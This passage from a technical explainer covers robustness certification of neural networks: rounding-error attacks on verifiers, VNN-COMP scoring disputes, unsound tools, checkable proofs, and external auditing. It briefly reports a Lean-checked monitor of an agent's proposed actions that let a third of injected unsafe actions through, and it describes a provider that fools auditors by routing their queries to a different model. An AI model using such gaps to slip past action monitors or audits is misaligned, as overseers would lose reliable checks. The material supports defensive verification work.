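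Attackers may also resubmit the same picture. If the true vote is almost tied, the wrong class has about a 0.04% chance of getting 67 votes out of 100. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of this happening at least once is about 35%, so a service that relies on α has to limit retries as well.

### Rounding in a verified network

Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A network's output therefore depends on the order in which the processor adds its numbers, and a proof that assumes exact real numbers doesn't account for this. The verifier's bounds may also be slightly wrong, because it computes them with the same rounded arithmetic.

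In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) used this gap to attack verified networks. They took images that a complete verifier could only just certify and searched near the edge of the certified set for changes that rounding error would cause the network to misclassify. They found adversarial examples in regions that the verifier had certified as safe. They also constructed a network whose weights made an incomplete verifier certify a false property. They propose that verifiers account for rounding both in the network and in their own calculations, either by modelling it exactly or by allowing for the largest possible error.

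Allowing for rounding makes little difference when the margin is large. If a verifier proves that "cat" leads by at least 0.1 and rounding can change the lead by at most 0.0001, the certificate still holds. But many tools make no such allowance. In the 2026 contest report by Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding on ordinary processors, but they do not claim this for graphics processors. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi state that their soundness theorems hold in real arithmetic, while most of their published results come from standard rounded arithmetic. They separately check the softmax step using intervals that allow for rounding.

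### Rounding in the noise

Smoothing tolerates rounding inside the base classifier, because the theorem covers any function of the noisy input, but rounding when the noise is added can invalidate the certificate. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) constructs a case in which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example exists at distance 0.8. It extends the construction to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10.

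This can happen, for example, on a machine that keeps three significant decimal digits. Suppose a colour value is 0.567 and the noise lies between −1.00 and −1.56. The machine stores noise of that size to only two decimal places, so the sum always ends in 3. For example, adding −1.23 gives −0.663, and adding −1.50 gives −0.933. If an attacker changes the colour value to 0.568, the sum always ends in 2. A base classifier that reads the last digit can therefore tell the two pictures apart despite the noise, whereas the theorem assumes that the distributions of their noisy versions overlap.

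An ordinary network is unlikely to have learned such a trick. The danger is greater when an auditor certifies a model from a supplier who might want a false certificate, and smoothing is supposed to work even when the model isn't trusted. Voráček and Hein propose a sampling procedure that stays sound in rounded arithmetic and needs only fair coin flips. It runs almost as fast as standard sampling and gave matching certificates for the ordinary classifiers they tested.

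### One counterexample, two machines

In November 2025 the organizers of the verification contest told participants that some inputs broke a property on one machine but not on another. They had therefore scored the tools twice, as Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, explained. One scoring accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property exactly when the organizers ran it again. The other allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The change swapped only the fifth and sixth places, but it had a large effect on the number of wrong answers that Kaulen and colleagues counted in the main track:

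| Tool | Wrong answers, exact check | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

Rounding at the edge of the permitted set may explain much of the difference. Attacks tend to push inputs to that edge, where a tiny error can put them outside. If so, many of these properties probably have an exact counterexample slightly further inside the set. But a tolerance can also make a true property look false by admitting inputs that the proof did not have to cover.

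For 2026, the organizers required every counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly, and they evaluated each one with fixed software versions on an ordinary processor. If the output missed the violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample could not be used against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline verdicts are therefore reproducible only within the contest. An aircraft manufacturer can fix the processor and software in the same way. A cloud service that runs one model on several kinds of hardware would need a proof with enough margin for all of them.

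### Proofs of false properties

Most contest benchmarks can reveal a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team therefore built SoundnessBench, whose 2025 version contained 50 properties, all false, with counterexamples designed to escape standard attacks. NeuralSAT reported proofs of 12 of them, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, reported proofs of 18. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50. The exact scoring gave NeuralSAT and CORA full points for those 30 proofs, even though it also credited α,β-CROWN with refuting the same properties.

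The 2026 version has 60 properties, some of them apparently true. Five tools, including NeuralSAT and CORA, each received credit for 14 proofs. CORA had no wrong answers this time, α,β-CROWN had one, and NeuralSAT had eight. A wrong answer may not be a false proof, because the contest also penalizes missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, a new tool, had 955 wrong answers in the main track. Its developer blames poor results partly on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

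A more troubling result from 2026 drew no penalty. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Yet ACT came tenth overall and solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances. Its claims may be right, but the benchmark gives little evidence either way, because a program that printed "proved" for every instance would have received the same score. The proposers had removed most pictures with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools.

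### What NNV ran on CIFAR-100

NNV's 2025 result on CIFAR-100 raises a different problem. NNV reported proofs of 190 of the 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 100 and refuted 29. NNV must therefore have claimed proofs of at least 19 properties that α,β-CROWN refuted, and the scoring with tolerance marked exactly 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong. The ten properties that NNV did not claim to prove were all among the 29, so it claimed a proof of every property that α,β-CROWN did not refute.

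That year's entry included NNV's usual method, which computes a set containing every possible output, and conformal inference, which might explain the result. In VeriVITAL's example of conformal inference, a program measures the output for 100,000 random inputs and computes a region that, with 99.95% confidence, contains the outputs for more than 99.99% of further random inputs. That guarantee can hold even when adversarial examples exist, if they fill less than a ten-thousandth of the perturbation set. If NNV used this method, the 19 errors need not indicate a bug.

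Circumstantial evidence suggests that NNV used conformal inference on CIFAR-100. Its developers said that they chose a method for each benchmark and that only conformal inference used the graphics processor, and they entered the tool on a machine that had one. NNV proved nothing on TinyImageNet, whose network is about the same size as CIFAR-100's, which is hard to explain if it used the same method on both. However, VeriVITAL's *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP* and *Verification Methods* describe the group's contest strategy as random sampling followed by its usual analysis, and do not mention conformal inference. None of these sources states which method NNV used on CIFAR-100.

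The 19 errors are therefore weak evidence against either method. In 2026 NNV reported 93 proofs and 12 counterexamples on this benchmark and received no penalties. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents conformal inference as a complement to sound analysis where deterministic verification is intractable. That use is reasonable, but the contest records both proofs and statistical estimates as "holds", so readers of the scores cannot tell them apart.

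### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check because anyone can run the network on it. Researchers want verifiers to supply something equally easy to check when they declare a property true. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system.

In the two-input example from the discussion of branch and bound, the verifier proved that $z \le 2.5$ by dividing the inputs into three final cases. In one of them both neurons are on, so $z = 2x_1$, and the input limits require $x_1 \le 1$. Doubling that limit gives $z \le 2$, which contradicts $z > 2.5$. A proof file would record the cases and the multipliers that produce the contradiction in each one, here the number 2. A checker then confirms that the cases cover every input and repeats the arithmetic with exact fractions. The check doesn't depend on how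 the verifier chose the cases or the multipliers.

The checker can be short enough for people to inspect even when the verifier is complicated. This would be particularly useful for tools such as Vibecheck, since an AI agent wrote most of its code. But a hard property can have thousands of cases, each with its own multipliers, and a transformer would also need checkable bounds for softmax. The checked statement still applies only to exact arithmetic unless its conditions include rounding. The contest organizers called mandatory proofs a long-term goal in both 2025 and 2026.

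A checked proof also covers only what its conditions describe. Koomullil uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to verify the software around a language model. In one experiment, a Lean-checked program decided whether an agent's proposed actions met stated safety conditions. It blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil injected, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The other 33% got past the Lean-checked program because the conditions were incomplete.

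### Auditing from outside

An outside auditor with query access can run smoothing on a closed model. If the service resizes the noisy images or clips their pixel values, the certificate still holds, because the theorem treats those steps as part of the base classifier. But the certificate covers the vote that the auditor takes over noisy copies of the input, so users are protected only if the service or an intermediary takes the same kind of vote.

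The auditor also has to assume that the same model answers all 100,000 queries and remains in use afterwards. A dishonest provider could easily recognize the heavily noisy pictures and send them to a more robust model than the one that serves customers. Even an honest provider may replace the model after the audit. Repeating some old queries can reveal a change but cannot rule one out. If a new model answers 1% of the old queries differently, repeating 300 of them chosen at random will miss the change about 5% of the time. A change that affects only a few chosen inputs would be much harder to find.

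An auditor who gets the weights for verification can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weight file, which makes any later change detectable. The fingerprint does not prove that the service runs that file. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the verification of an open-weight model, but a customer of a hosted version still has to trust the host or rely on hardware that can attest to what it is running. With checkable proofs, the developer could do the computationally demanding search and the auditor could check the result independently.

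### After an update

Retraining changes the function, so neither kind of certificate still applies. Smoothing can use the same program to collect new votes, or reuse the old votes if the two models rarely disagree, as described earlier. A verifier can try the old division into cases first but has to recompute the bounds. For a network with a limited Lipschitz constant, the developer only has to recompute the constant and run the network once per input.

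Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, has the same effect even when accuracy barely changes. It can also weaken a Lipschitz bound built into the design. If rounding raises the Lipschitz constant of each of 32 layers from 1 to 1.01, the bound for the network rises from 1 to 1.37 and every certified radius shrinks by 27%, before counting any change in the margin. Verifying a whole range of weights at once can prepare for quantization, and Tumlin and colleagues include a method for this in NNV. If the property holds when every weight can move by up to half a quantization step, the proof also covers the quantized network, provided that the rest of the calculation stays the same. The wider ranges make the bounds looser, so fewer properties will be verified.

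A language model's prompt template, the fixed text that a service places around each user's message, is also part of the certified function. A new template can change every vote in randomized smoothing, and it changes the numbers that enter attention in a white-box proof. If the template includes today's date, the function changes every day. The developer can keep the template fixed, certify each version separately, or include the permitted changes in the perturbation set. The last option makes the certificate harder to obtain.
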